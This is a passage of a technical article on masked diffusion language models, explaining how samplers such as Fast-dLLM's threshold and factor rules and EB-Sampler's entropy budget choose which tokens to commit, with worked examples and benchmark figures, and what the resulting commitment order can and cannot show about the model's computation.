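# Adaptive parallel unmasking in diffusion language models and what the order of commitment reveals

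## How masked diffusion models write text, and what a commitment record is

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by filling in blanks. It starts with a fixed row of blanks and predicts a token (a word or a piece of a word) for every blank at once. It then fills in some of those predictions and runs again, repeating until no blanks remain. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write text one token at a time, strictly from left to right. A masked diffusion model can write the end of a sentence before its beginning, and the order can differ from one response to the next.

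The order of commitment is easy to log. The sampler, the procedure that selects which predictions to keep after each run of the network, largely determines how far the log can be read as a trace of what the model computed first.

### The generation loop

An autoregressive model calculates the probability of a text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. It predicts each token only from the tokens to its left. A masked diffusion model learns the more general task of predicting hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To train LLaDA, introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues drew a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, replaced each token of a training text with a mask symbol with probability t, and trained the network to recover the hidden tokens. Because t varies over the whole range, some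 training texts have one word missing and others have almost nothing left. The network needs training on the nearly empty texts to be able to write from scratch.

Generation then runs as a loop.

1. The sampler places a canvas of mask symbols after the prompt, for instance 256 of them. The length is fixed in advance; a shorter response fills the surplus positions with end-of-text tokens.
2. The network reads the prompt and the canvas in one forward pass and returns, for every blank, a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
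3. The sampler picks some of the blank positions.
4. At each position it picked, the sampler writes a token, usually the most probable one, and leaves the other positions blank. The loop goes back to step 2 until the canvas is full.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate mechanisms. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) even treats the language model as a fixed environment in which a second, tiny network makes the choices in step 3. The sampler discards the predictions it does not use, and the next pass computes new ones from the fuller canvas.

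Committing a token means writing it into the canvas, where it becomes context for later passes. Tokens committed after the same pass form a batch. The commitment record lists the pass after which the sampler filled each position. Nie and colleagues show one by shading the tokens in a sample response about a runner's distance, with darker shading for tokens committed after later passes.

In a toy example of such a record, the prompt asks for 12 × 4, the canvas has five positions, and the sampler commits the two most confident predictions after each pass. The probabilities below are invented, and the top prediction at every position is correct from the first pass on.

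| | "12" | "×" | "4" | "=" | "48" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, pass 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Top probability, pass 2 | filled | 0.98 | 0.96 | filled | 0.80 |
| Top probability, pass 3 | filled | filled | filled | filled | 0.99 |
| Committed after pass | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The bottom row is the commitment record, which shows that the equals sign and the 12 were committed first and the answer last. A sampler that committed everything above 0.8 would have written four tokens after the first pass, and one that committed everything above 0.5 would have finished after that pass. The network's first-pass predictions are the same in all three cases.

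### Confidence, entropy and margin

Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* that, with a perfect predictor, the order in which a sampler fills positions would not affect the distribution over texts, as long as it fills them one at a time. This follows from the chain rule of probability. Trained networks, however, predict some blanks more accurately than others, and their errors add up differently along different orders. A good sampler therefore favors blanks where the network is likely to be right. The error can't be measured directly during sampling, so the sampler uses a proxy computed from the prediction itself.

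Three such scores are common. Write p(v) for the probability that the network gives to token v at one blank position.

- Confidence is the probability of the top prediction: max p(v).
- Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is: H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and H = 0 means certainty.
- Margin is the gap between the two leading candidates: p(first) − p(second).

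A sampler that uses confidence or margin fills the position with the highest value first, while one that uses entropy fills the position with the lowest. These measures often agree, but they can differ. For example, blank A could have two tokens with probability 0.5 each, while blank B has one token at 0.55 and forty-five others at 0.01 each. Confidence and margin are both higher for B, so a sampler using either would start there. A sampler using entropy would start with A, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats against 2.40 for B. Which position "the model was surest of" therefore depends on the measure, and two samplers using the same forward pass can start in different places.

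Ben-Hamu and colleagues compared all three scores on LLaDA, committing one token per pass, and each score beat picking positions at random. Random picking is the textbook procedure in the sense that it matches the way training hides tokens. But a random number generator sets the order, so the commitment record carries no information about which blanks were easy for the network to fill.

### Committing a fixed number per pass

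The older rule for speeding up generation, which came to text from image generation, is to commit the k highest-scoring tokens after every pass. *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) represents an image as a grid of tokens, all masked at the start. In each pass, it draws a token for every masked position, uses the probability of that token as its confidence, keeps the tokens with the highest confidence and masks the rest again. A schedule fixed in advance sets how many to keep. The best schedule tested followed a cosine curve, keeping few tokens in the early passes and many in the late ones, when there was more context. Eight passes were enough to generate an image that took 256 steps one token at a time.

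LLaDA uses nearly the same procedure with an even schedule. In one set of tests, Nie and colleagues gave the model 512 positions and 256 passes, so k was 2. They call the rule "low-confidence remasking" because the sampler provisionally fills every blank, then turns the least confident of those predictions back into masks. The name is misleading, since only predictions made in the current pass can be remasked. The algorithm assigns every token from an earlier pass a confidence of 1, which keeps it in place permanently. *MDPO* (2025) also observes that LLaDA's remasking strategies score only the tokens that were masked before the pass. The result is the same as committing the k most confident predictions and leaving every other position unchanged.

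In *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use "remasking" only for turning a written token back into a mask, and they test three add-on methods that do this: WINO, Saber and COVER. Without such an add-on, a commitment in a masked diffusion model is final.

When the sampler fills a fixed number of blanks k at each step, a token's place in the record depends on how its confidence ranks against that of the other blanks. Suppose k is 2. If twenty blanks all have a confidence of 0.99, the sampler fills two and leaves eighteen for later steps. If the two highest confidences are only 0.3, it fills those two blanks anyway. A late commitment may therefore mean that the network was unsure of the token, or only that the sampler had other blanks to fill first.

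### Why committing together is risky

A forward pass gives a separate distribution for each blank, not a joint distribution over several blanks. When a sampler commits two tokens together, it in effect replaces p(a, b | canvas) with p(a | canvas) × p(b | canvas), which is correct only if the two tokens are independent given the canvas.

In the standard illustration, which *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work by Song and Zhou, the model has to name a poker hand in two English words. "High card" and "full house" are both valid. If the network gives each hand a probability of one half, it gives "high" and "full" half each in the first blank, and "card" and "house" half each in the second. Drawing the two words independently then produces "high house" or "full card" half the time. If the sampler commits only "high", the network can use that word in the next pass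 and predict "card".

The problem remains even if the most probable token is always chosen at each position. Suppose that, in the distribution the network has learned, "high card" has probability 0.4, and "one pair" and "two pair" have 0.3 each. The most probable first word is "high", at 0.4, and the most probable second word is "pair", at 0.6. Together they make "high pair", which is not a poker hand and has zero probability in that distribution.

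The damage grows with the size of the batch. Ben-Hamu and colleagues raised k from 1 to 16 on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and performance fell whichever score they used to rank the blanks. A batch would be safe if its tokens carried no information about one another given what is already on the canvas, a condition that *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) calls contextual independence. Near-certain tokens come close to meeting it, because a position with only one likely candidate depends little on the other tokens in the batch. Newer samplers use this to vary the batch size. Fast-dLLM commits every token above a confidence threshold, and EB-Sampler, the method of Ben-Hamu and colleagues, commits tokens until an entropy budget is used up.

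The independence problem also limits what we can infer from a commitment record. If two tokens were committed in different batches, the network made its final prediction for the later one with the earlier one already in its input. Tokens within a batch have no order, and none of them can have been a response to another being written. Even across batches, the earlier token may not have influenced the later one, which may already have been the network's top prediction before the earlier token was committed.

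### Blocks and the cost of a pass

Most samplers for these models also impose an order that doesn't depend on scores. They divide the canvas into blocks of adjacent positions and finish each block before committing anything in the next. Frković and colleagues describe blocks of 32 positions as the current standard for LLaDA-style models. On a canvas of 256 positions, the sampler then can't commit a number at position 250 until the first 224 positions are full, however confident the network is about that number.

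The reason for blocks is an accident of training. LLaDA's instruction-tuned version learned from examples padded to equal length with end-of-text tokens, and it predicts those tokens very readily. A sampler that takes the most confident blanks anywhere on the canvas therefore scatters end-of-text tokens through the response. Nie and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems:

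| Choice of positions | LLaDA-8B Base | LLaDA-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3% | 72.0% |
| Most confident, whole canvas | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Most confident, blocks of 32 | 64.4% | 73.8% |

The base model, which was trained without such padding, gains nothing from blocks, but the instruction-tuned model needs them to work. The 12.9% result is also a reason for caution about early commitments in general, because the network's most confident predictions when every output position is still masked may be padding, unrelated to the problem.

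When a diffusion model generates text in blocks, its commitment record always has a coarse left-to-right order. Anyone claiming that the model "reasons from left to right" first has to remove the effect of the blocks.

Researchers measure the computation a response takes by the number of forward passes, also called the number of function evaluations (NFE). A 256-token canvas takes 256 passes at one token per pass and 128 at two. An autoregressive model also needs one pass per token, but each pass takes less computation because the model can store and reuse its computations on the text so far. LLaDA and Dream use attention in both directions, so they can't do this without approximation. They have no speed advantage unless they commit several tokens per pass, so nearly every practical commitment record consists of batches.

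### The models in the studies

Most of the published measurements come from two masked diffusion models, with a third, newer system of a different type.

- LLaDA-8B (February 2025) has 8 billion parameters. Researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.
- Dream-7B (April 2025) comes from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and trained it further on 580 billion tokens.
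- DiffusionGemma (2026) is Google DeepMind's conversion of its autoregressive Gemma 4. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token, and fills a canvas of 256 in about 12 passes on average.

DiffusionGemma is not a masked model. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), its canvas starts as random tokens from the vocabulary. After each pass, the sampler reconsiders the whole canvas, accepts the positions with the lowest entropy, and fills all the others with fresh random tokens. A position can therefore be accepted after one pass and rejected after the next, or accepted again with a different token. No acceptance is final until the canvas is finished, so anyone making a commitment record has to choose whether to log each position's first acceptance or its last.

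### Three meanings of "decided first"

Someone who says that a model "decided" on the answer before the explanation could have any of three events in mind.

A position has settled once its most probable token stays the same in all later passes, whether or not the sampler has written that token. Finding when this happened requires logging the predictions of every pass and checking them afterwards. DiffusionGemma uses a rougher test while it runs, stopping when the top predictions for the whole canvas are identical in two consecutive passes and the average entropy is at most 0.005 nats. In the multiplication example, all five positions settle in the first pass, although the commitment record spreads them over three passes.

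The sampler commits to a token when it writes it, and this can also happen too early. In a masked diffusion model, the sampling loop makes no further prediction at a position once it is filled, so any change that more context would have caused goes unseen. WINO provides some evidence about these changes because it erases tokens that look improbable given their surroundings and predicts them again. Frković and colleagues found that most of the erased positions got the same token back. This suggests that outright reversals are rare, but the surrounding text had already been generated with the original token in place, which makes its return less surprising.

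The third event happens inside the network, when its computation fixes a value that may not yet appear in the output. For example, a model could have computed that a total is 48 before determining where in the sentence the number will go. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. When the researchers classified the model's intermediate predictions on 800 user prompts, some matched a token that appeared a few positions away in the finished text. They interpreted these as candidate tokens whose exact position was not yet settled. They also note that DiffusionGemma can represent several candidates for one position without showing them in the text, partly because it carries a vector for each position from one pass to the next. LLaDA and Dream, run in the plain loop, carry forward only the canvas, so they have to recompute anything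 they had computed about an uncommitted token.

Of the three, only commitment can be read from every run without extra measurement. Settling requires the predictions from each pass, and internal fixation requires experiments on the network's activations or on what happens when someone changes the canvas. In practice, we need to know when the commitment record can stand in for the other two. It cannot for the 48 in the multiplication example, which was committed last even though its prediction settled in the first pass. The table also doesn't show whether the network had done the multiplication by that pass or was making a lucky guess.

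## Committing every token above a confidence threshold

Fast-dLLM (Wu et al., 2025) replaces the fixed batch size with a confidence threshold, 0.9 by default. It has become a common baseline for parallel sampling, and many later samplers keep its loop and change only the test for committing a token.

### The algorithm

Fast-dLLM works in blocks, normally of 32 positions. After each forward pass it chooses among the blanks of the current block in two steps.

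1. It commits every prediction with a confidence at or above the threshold.
2. If no prediction qualifies, it commits the single most confident one.

Step 2 is a fallback commit that keeps the sampler from getting stuck. If a pass committed nothing, the canvas would stay the same and the next pass would return the same predictions. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) calls this step "implicit exploration", in contrast to the "exploitation" of predictions that are already confident. In the commitment record, a token committed this way at a confidence of 0.35 looks the same as one that passed the threshold at 0.99. Batch size isn't enough to tell them apart, because a fallback commit is always a batch of one, and sometimes only one token passes the threshold. The confidence has to be logged along with the pass number.

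The blocks also let Fast-dLLM cache the network's internal computations for the text outside the current block. It reuses them while it fills that block and refreshes them once the block is full. The cached values are slightly out of date, but Wu and colleagues found that they change little between neighboring passes, so the approximation reduces accuracy only slightly.

The record of commitment order has a more definite meaning under the threshold rule than under a fixed batch size. Except for fallback commits, it shows the first pass after a token's block opened in which the token's confidence reached 0.9. A token no longer waits because equally certain tokens in the same block filled the batch. It may still have waited for its block to open, and it may have been the top prediction at a confidence of 0.6 for many passes before reaching 0.9.

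### The factor rule and a worked example

Wu and colleagues also propose a second test, the factor rule, which takes the size of the batch into account. The sampler sorts the blanks in the block by confidence, from highest to lowest, and writes c(n) for the n-th confidence. It then commits the top n tokens, where n is the largest number for which

(n + 1)(1 − c(n)) < f

and f is a constant chosen in advance. If even n = 1 fails, the sampler again commits the most confident token.

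Suppose that five blanks remain in a block, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.60.

| n | c(n) | (n + 1)(1 − c(n)) | Threshold 0.9 | Factor f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | commit | commit |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.09 | commit | commit |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | commit | commit |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.45 | commit | wait |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.40 | wait | wait |

The threshold rule commits four of the five tokens together, so only four of the ten pairs have a recorded order, those that include the last token. The other six pairs are ties. The factor rule commits three tokens, which leaves three ties and six ordered pairs. The remaining pair, the tokens at 0.91 and 0.60, depends on the next pass, when the network has three more words as input and both confidences may have changed. A threshold of 0.5 would have committed all five tokens at once and left ten ties.

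With f = 1, the lowest confidence in a batch must exceed 0.67 for two tokens, 0.90 for nine and 0.95 for nineteen. The factor rule is therefore more lenient than a 0.9 threshold for batches of fewer than nine tokens and stricter for batches of more than nine.

### When committing together is safe

The formula comes from a theorem about when it's safe to ignore the dependence between tokens. If the network's top prediction for each of n tokens has a confidence above 1 − ε, and (n + 1)ε ≤ 1, then these predictions together are also the most probable combination under the joint distribution. Choosing the tokens in parallel therefore gives the same result as choosing them in sequence.

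The proof compares two bounds. Each top prediction is wrong with a probability below ε, so the probability that at least one of the n predictions is wrong is below nε. The combination of top predictions therefore has a joint probability above 1 − nε. Any other combination contains a different token in at least one position, and the network gives that token a probability below ε, so the whole combination also has a probability below ε. If 1 − nε is at least ε, which is the theorem's condition, the combination of top predictions is the most probable one.

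The same argument applies to a sampler that fills these positions one at a time. The top predictions for the first k positions it fills have a joint probability above 1 − kε, and replacing the latest one with any other token brings that probability below ε. The sampler therefore picks the top prediction at every position, whatever order it follows. So when a batch meets the condition, committing one of its tokens before the others would not have changed any of them.

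At a threshold of 0.9, ε is 0.1 and the theorem covers at most nine tokens with confidence barely above the threshold. If every token in the batch has a confidence above 0.99, the theorem covers up to 99. The four tokens in the example are well within the limit, but the threshold rule doesn't enforce it, so it would also commit twenty tokens at 0.91, which is more than the theorem covers.

Wu and colleagues show that the limit is exact by constructing a counterexample just beyond it. For ten tokens, suppose the combination of top predictions has a probability slightly below 1/11. Ten other combinations, each differing from it in a different position, have slightly more than 1/11 each. Every top prediction then has a confidence of about 10/11, or 0.909, so a threshold of 0.9 commits all ten. The resulting text is less probable than any of the ten alternatives. This is a worst case, and Wu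 and colleagues expect real batches slightly over the limit to be decoded correctly most of the time.

The guarantee also applies only to greedy choices, where the sampler always takes the top prediction. For random draws, the theorem bounds the total variation distance between parallel and joint sampling, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. This distance is less than (3n − 1)ε/2. With n = 9 tokens and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

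### Whether the network has a joint distribution

The theorem assumes that the network's predictions all come from one joint distribution. Training does not enforce this, so the predictions for different sets of visible tokens may contradict one another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that real models typically come close to satisfying it.

*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) tested whether the predictions of LLaDA-2.1-mini, a later model in the LLaDA family, fit a single joint distribution. The test used 1,000 passages of web text, each with a fixed 128-token continuation. It revealed the true tokens one per pass, in different orders within blocks of 32, and added up the log probabilities the model gave them. If the model had a consistent joint distribution, the chain rule would make the total the same for every order. Instead, the average ranged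 from −3.00 nats per token for left-to-right order to −3.49 for an order that always revealed the least likely true token first. These averages correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 5.0% and 3.0% per token.

The assumption is false, but the 0.49-nat gap overstates the problem for a threshold sampler. No practical sampler would use the worst order, which requires knowing the text in advance and picking the hardest token every time. Revealing the most likely true token first gave almost the same total as going from left to right. The tokens in the test were also hard to predict, while the theorem concerns tokens above 90% confidence.

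Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM++*, ran a more direct check on LLaDA-8B. Whenever the sampler committed a batch, they also filled the same positions one token at a time from the same canvas, most confident first, and compared the results. Under the factor rule with f = 1, the two results matched for 95.9% of batches on GSM8K and 95.8% on MBPP's programming tasks. Every multi-token batch at that setting satisfies the condition of Theorem 1, so the results would always have matched if the network had a consistent joint distribution. The inconsistency therefore changed the text in about 4% of batches. With f = 0.75, agreement rose to 96.5% and 97.1%. They did not run this comparison for the threshold rule.

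They also held out one token from a batch, revealed the others, and recomputed the prediction for the held-out token. Its top prediction changed in about 1% of cases under the factor rule with f = 1. For most ties in a record of this kind, the tokens would therefore have been the same in any order.

But the exceptions add up over a whole response. GSM8K responses took about 60 passes under the factor rule, so a 4% rate allows for about two altered batches per response, and each altered token becomes context for every token committed later. When Kasa and colleagues compared the threshold rule, the factor rule and a third rule of their own, the wording differed between rules on 1,204 of 1,319 problems, but the correctness of the answer differed on only 171. The responses usually shared a template and sentence structure but contained different digits or intermediate values. Records from two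 samplers on the same prompt therefore usually describe two different texts, and comparing them token by token can be misleading.

### Speed and accuracy

On GSM8K with a canvas of 256 positions, the threshold rule without the cache took LLaDA from 6.7 tokens per second to 16.5, while accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.2%. The sampler committed 3.25 tokens per pass on average. Wu and colleagues found similar results on other benchmarks, although Dream gained less speed and lost more accuracy on MBPP:

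| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B Instruct, accuracy | Speedup | Dream-7B Base, accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 79.2% | 2.5× | 75.0% → 74.2% | 1.6× |
| MATH | 33.5% → 33.4% | 2.7× | 38.4% → 37.9% | 2.4× |
| HumanEval | 41.5% → 43.9% | 3.3× | 49.4% → 49.4% | 2.0× |
| MBPP | 29.4% → 28.4% | 4.1× | 56.6% → 53.8% | 2.8× |

The paper's headline speedup of 27.6 times comes from a different setting. The prompt contained eight worked examples, the canvas had 1,024 positions, and the sampler used the fuller version of the cache, which also stores computations for the blanks after the current block. Parallel commitment alone raised throughput from 0.7 to 9.3 tokens per second, a factor of 13.3, and adding the cache raised it to 19.3. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 76.0%.

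Even the 13.3-fold speedup comes in large part from the long canvas. The baseline took 266 seconds per problem at 0.7 tokens per second, counting only tokens before the end-of-text token. Its responses were therefore about 190 tokens long, so it spent more than 800 of its 1,024 passes writing padding, one token at a time. The threshold rule finished in about 100 passes. The 2.5-fold gain on the shorter canvas better indicates how much parallel commitment speeds up ordinary text generation.

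The cache also affects the record, so two runs with the same model, prompt and threshold can produce different records if only one uses a cache. On the long canvas, the cache cut the time per pass from 0.26 seconds to 0.09 but raised the number of passes from about 100 to about 140, because the slightly outdated computations changed the confidences enough to delay many commitments.

The threshold itself has a larger effect. On GSM8K, the average batch grew from 3.25 tokens at a threshold of 0.9 to 4.24 at 0.8, 5.12 at 0.7 and 7.01 at 0.5. Wu and colleagues also print the model's responses to a short problem about the bolts of fiber in a robe. The model wrote exactly the same text at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, but it took 12 passes at 0.8 and 20 at 0.9, so the batches must have differed. At 0.7 it needed only 9 passes, but it wrote "it takes takes". This looks like a blend of "it takes" and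 "the robe takes", the same kind of mistake as "high house" in the poker example.

### Using the whole confidence profile

The factor rule looks only at the weakest token in a proposed batch. In effect it treats 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91 as if all four were 0.91. Fast-dLLM++ uses all the confidences. For the top n tokens it computes two bounds:

- L(n) = c(1) + … + c(n) − (n − 1), a lower bound on the probability that all n tokens are right together.
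- U(n) = 1 − c(n), an upper bound on the probability of any other combination.

The sampler commits n tokens, where n is the largest number for which L(n) − U(n) exceeds a margin δ. This is the same as the factor rule with f = 1 − δ when all the confidences are equal, but it can commit more tokens when they differ. In the five-blank example, L(5) is 4.42 − 4 = 0.42 and U(5) is 0.40. With δ = 0, the rule commits all five tokens, including the one with confidence 0.60, while the matching factor rule with f = 1 stops at four. The theorem's guarantee covers this five-token batch, again assuming a consistent joint distribution. At the recommended margin of 0.25, Fast-dLLM++ also stops at four.

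With LLaDA on GSM8K, Fast-dLLM++ committed 4.24 tokens per pass, compared with 2.88 for the threshold rule on the same hardware. Its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 77.6% for the threshold rule. Across eight combinations of benchmark and canvas length, it was 1.36 times as fast on average, and average accuracy changed by half a point.

This kind of rule was less accurate on MBPP. The threshold rule solved 27.4% of the tasks, Fast-dLLM++ 25.3%, and the factor rule with f = 1 only 21.4%. Kasa and colleagues attribute most of the drop to overconfidence, meaning that the network assigns its predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy warrants. When they subtracted 0.06 from every confidence before applying the test, the share of batches that disagreed with one-at-a-time filling fell from 2.30% to 0.46%, and the score rose to 25.7%. But the correction also shrank the batches, which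 removed the speed advantage. The sampler then needed about as many passes as the plain threshold rule, which still scored higher.

### Thresholds that change during generation

Other samplers keep the simple test but change the threshold during decoding, usually because confidence tends to rise as more tokens are filled in. A fixed threshold may therefore delay tokens that could already be committed.

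Shen, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Throughput of Diffusion-based Large Language Models*, present CadLLM, which lowers the threshold linearly as the response fills up and enlarges the next block when recent confidence has been high. On GSM8K it reached 120 tokens per second at 78.0% accuracy, compared with 90 at 79.0% for Fast-dLLM's fixed threshold. Shen and colleagues argue that the changing threshold is essential, because the number of passes nearly quadrupled to 337,664 when they switched it off. But that is exactly 256 passes for each of the 1,319 test problems, so the sampler without it was committing one token per pass. The experiment therefore shows the value of having a threshold at all, while the comparison with Fast-dLLM is the relevant evidence on varying it.

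CAI-DLLM, by Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026), starts each block at a threshold of 0.90 and lowers it along a cosine curve, to 0.70 in the first of four blocks and to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in the next three. It also multiplies the threshold by a factor that depends on the position within the 64-token block, from 0.80 for the first sixteen positions to 1.10 for the last sixteen. On LLaDA, each token also has a limit of 8, 32 or 64 passes, based mainly on its confidence in the first pass. When a token reaches its limit, the sampler commits the current prediction, however uncertain it is.

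The position factors directly affect the order of commitment by setting a lower threshold for earlier tokens. When decoding of a block begins, a token in the first sixteen positions needs a confidence of 0.72, while one in the last sixteen needs 0.98. Amin and colleagues chose these factors because the model already tended to commit tokens in the first half of a block sooner, so the rule exaggerates an existing tendency. A record of commitments from CAI-DLLM would show a left-to-right order within blocks even if the network's confidence had no such pattern.

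The budgets rest on Amin and colleagues' finding that tokens with higher first-pass confidence stabilize sooner. They counted a token as stable once its top prediction had stayed the same for three passes in a row. On GSM8K, tokens with a first-pass confidence above 0.50 became stable after about 5 passes, and those below 0.25 after about 30 to 50. A record of commitments under a 0.9 threshold loses this information. The abstract reports that CAI-DLLM made LLaDA 18.2 times faster on GSM8K and raised accuracy from 76.27% to 77.41%, but that is still 2.3 points below the 79.68% scored without a cache or parallel commitment.

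*Swordsman* (2026) sets the threshold by entropy instead of position. The threshold is higher in blocks where the network is uncertain, and it drops as the block's average entropy falls. A confidence high enough to commit a token in one block can therefore be too low in a more uncertain block, so a token's place in the commitment order depends on how uncertain its neighbors are.

*Beyond Static Cutoffs* (2025) calibrates the threshold to the task. Within a dataset, average confidence followed almost the same pattern over blocks and passes for every input, with a cosine similarity near 1, so one set of thresholds can serve the whole task. Much of the timing in a commitment record is therefore typical of the task. To learn something about a particular response, a researcher would have to compare its record with the average for similar prompts.

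### Which thresholds are in use

The original threshold of 0.9 is still in use. It is the default in Fast-dLLM v2, a 2025 model converted from an autoregressive one. Several samplers from 2026 also used it in the code that Kasa and colleagues tested, including Swordsman, DSB (which moves the block boundaries during generation) and Streaming-dLLM (which prunes the blanks after the current block). DC-Leap, another 2026 sampler, uses 0.70. WINO uses 0.6, but it can erase a token later, which reduces the risk. DiffusionGemma, released in 2026, selects positions by entropy and has no confidence threshold for accepting them.

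Researchers often vary the threshold. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) uses Fast-dLLM's loop with blocks of 32 and reports results at 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tries values from 0.75 to 0.95 on LLaDA and from 0.90 to 0.99 on Dream. With Dream on MATH, its method came within 0.8 points of a more cautious decoder only at 0.99. A confidence of 0.9 evidently doesn't mean the same thing in every model, and a commitment record is hard to interpret without the threshold used.

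### Training the model to pass the threshold sooner

All these samplers leave the network as it is. In *dParallel*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) changed the network so that it becomes confident about more tokens at once. They had observed that in each pass LLaDA is confident about only a few blanks, usually those next to existing text. Once the sampler fills these, LLaDA becomes confident about the next few. High confidence therefore spreads roughly from left to right through the response, which limits how fast a threshold sampler can go.

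To train the model, they first let it write responses to a set of prompts in the ordinary way and, for LLaDA, discarded those with wrong answers. They then masked half the tokens in one block of a response, left the earlier blocks visible and masked the later ones completely. The training objective rewards the model for recovering the tokens it originally wrote and lowers the entropy of its predictions, but only at positions where the top prediction is already correct. The model learns to be more certain of tokens it would have chosen anyway. Training took ten hours on eight graphics cards.

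On GSM8K, the original LLaDA scored 75.7% with 256 passes, and the threshold rule reduced the number of passes to 72 with a score of 75.5%. The retrained model, which used an entropy threshold of 0.45 or 0.5 instead of a confidence threshold, scored 76.1% with 30 passes. Both parts of the training objective were necessary. The model scored 73.5% with 53 passes when trained on only the first part, and 57.8% with 23 passes when trained on only the second.

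The result means that the order of commitment depends on training as well as on the sampler. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of a response about a runner. The original model, committing one token per pass, took more than ten passes to write "To determine how many kilometers Lily can run in eight hours, we need". The retrained model wrote it in two. The original model committed "kilometers" before "Lily" and "Lily" before "hours", but most of those differences disappear in the retrained model, although the sentence is the same. The early commitment of "kilometers" reflected how confident one version of the network was at that point, and ten hours of training were enough to change it.

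## Committing tokens until an entropy budget is spent

A confidence threshold tests each token separately, so it doesn't limit the total uncertainty of a batch. EB-Sampler, by Ben-Hamu and colleagues, limits that total by adding up the entropies of the most certain predictions until they exceed a budget γ, measured in nats. Google DeepMind ships a version of this rule with DiffusionGemma.

### The rule

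After each forward pass, EB-Sampler takes three steps.

1. It sorts the blanks by an error proxy (confidence, entropy or margin), with the most promising blank first.
2. It finds the largest leading set U of that list for which Σ H(i) − max H(i) ≤ γ, where H(i) is the entropy at blank i and both the sum and the maximum run over U.
3. It commits every token in U.

With γ = 0 the sampler commits one token at a time, unless some predictions have an entropy of exactly zero. With an infinite γ it fills the whole canvas after the first pass.

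The five blanks from the threshold example show the values in between. Suppose that all the remaining probability at each blank belongs to a single alternative token. Spreading it over more tokens would raise the entropies.

| n | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Sum minus largest | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | commit | commit | commit |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.06 | commit | commit | commit |
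| 3 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.19 | wait | commit | commit |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.303 | 0.39 | wait | wait | commit |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.69 | wait | wait | wait |

A budget of γ = 0.4 gives the same batch as the 0.9 threshold, and 0.1 is much stricter. Under the same assumption about the alternatives, a budget of 0.1 allows at most two tokens per batch if each has a confidence of 0.99, or thirteen if each has 0.999.

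The budget also makes a token's commitment depend on the other tokens again, as it does when the sampler commits a fixed number per pass. At γ = 0.2, the sampler leaves the token at 0.91 for a later pass only because three more certain tokens have used up the budget.

The rule subtracts the largest entropy in a batch, so the least certain token doesn't count toward the budget. If only the blanks at 0.99 and 0.60 remained, a budget of 0.1 would commit both. A batch of one always totals zero, so EB-Sampler needs no fallback commit. The threshold rule commits a token at 0.60 only as a fallback, in a batch of its own, but EB-Sampler can commit it alongside near-certain ones, which makes batch size an even weaker indicator of how sure the network was.

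### Where the bound comes from

Let q be the true distribution of text, p the network's predictions and c the current canvas. The sampler gives the tokens of a batch U the probability Π p(x_i | c), while their true joint probability is q(x_U | c). The error of the batch is the average of log [q(x_U | c) / Π p(x_i | c)] over texts drawn from q. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they agree.

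Multiplying and dividing the ratio by Π q(x_i | c) splits the error into two parts:

- Model error is Σ KL(q(x_i | c) ‖ p(x_i | c)). It comes from wrong predictions at individual blanks.
- Joint dependence error is KL(q(x_U | c) ‖ Π q(x_i | c)). It comes from drawing the tokens independently, and it would remain even if every individual prediction were perfect.

The sum of both parts over all passes equals the error of the whole text if the sampler chooses positions by a deterministic rule. Otherwise, the sum is an upper bound on that error. A sampler that fills one blank per pass has no joint dependence error, only model error.

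The joint dependence error equals the sum of the tokens' individual entropies minus the joint entropy of the batch. A group of tokens is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member, so the joint entropy is at least max H(i). The joint dependence error is therefore at most Σ H(i) − max H(i), which is the quantity EB-Sampler compares with γ.

In the poker example with two equally likely hands, "high card" and "full house", each blank has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The first word determines the second, so the pair also has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The error of committing both words at once is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69 nats, which equals the bound. With any budget below that, the sampler writes one word and runs the network again.

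### Where the argument is approximate

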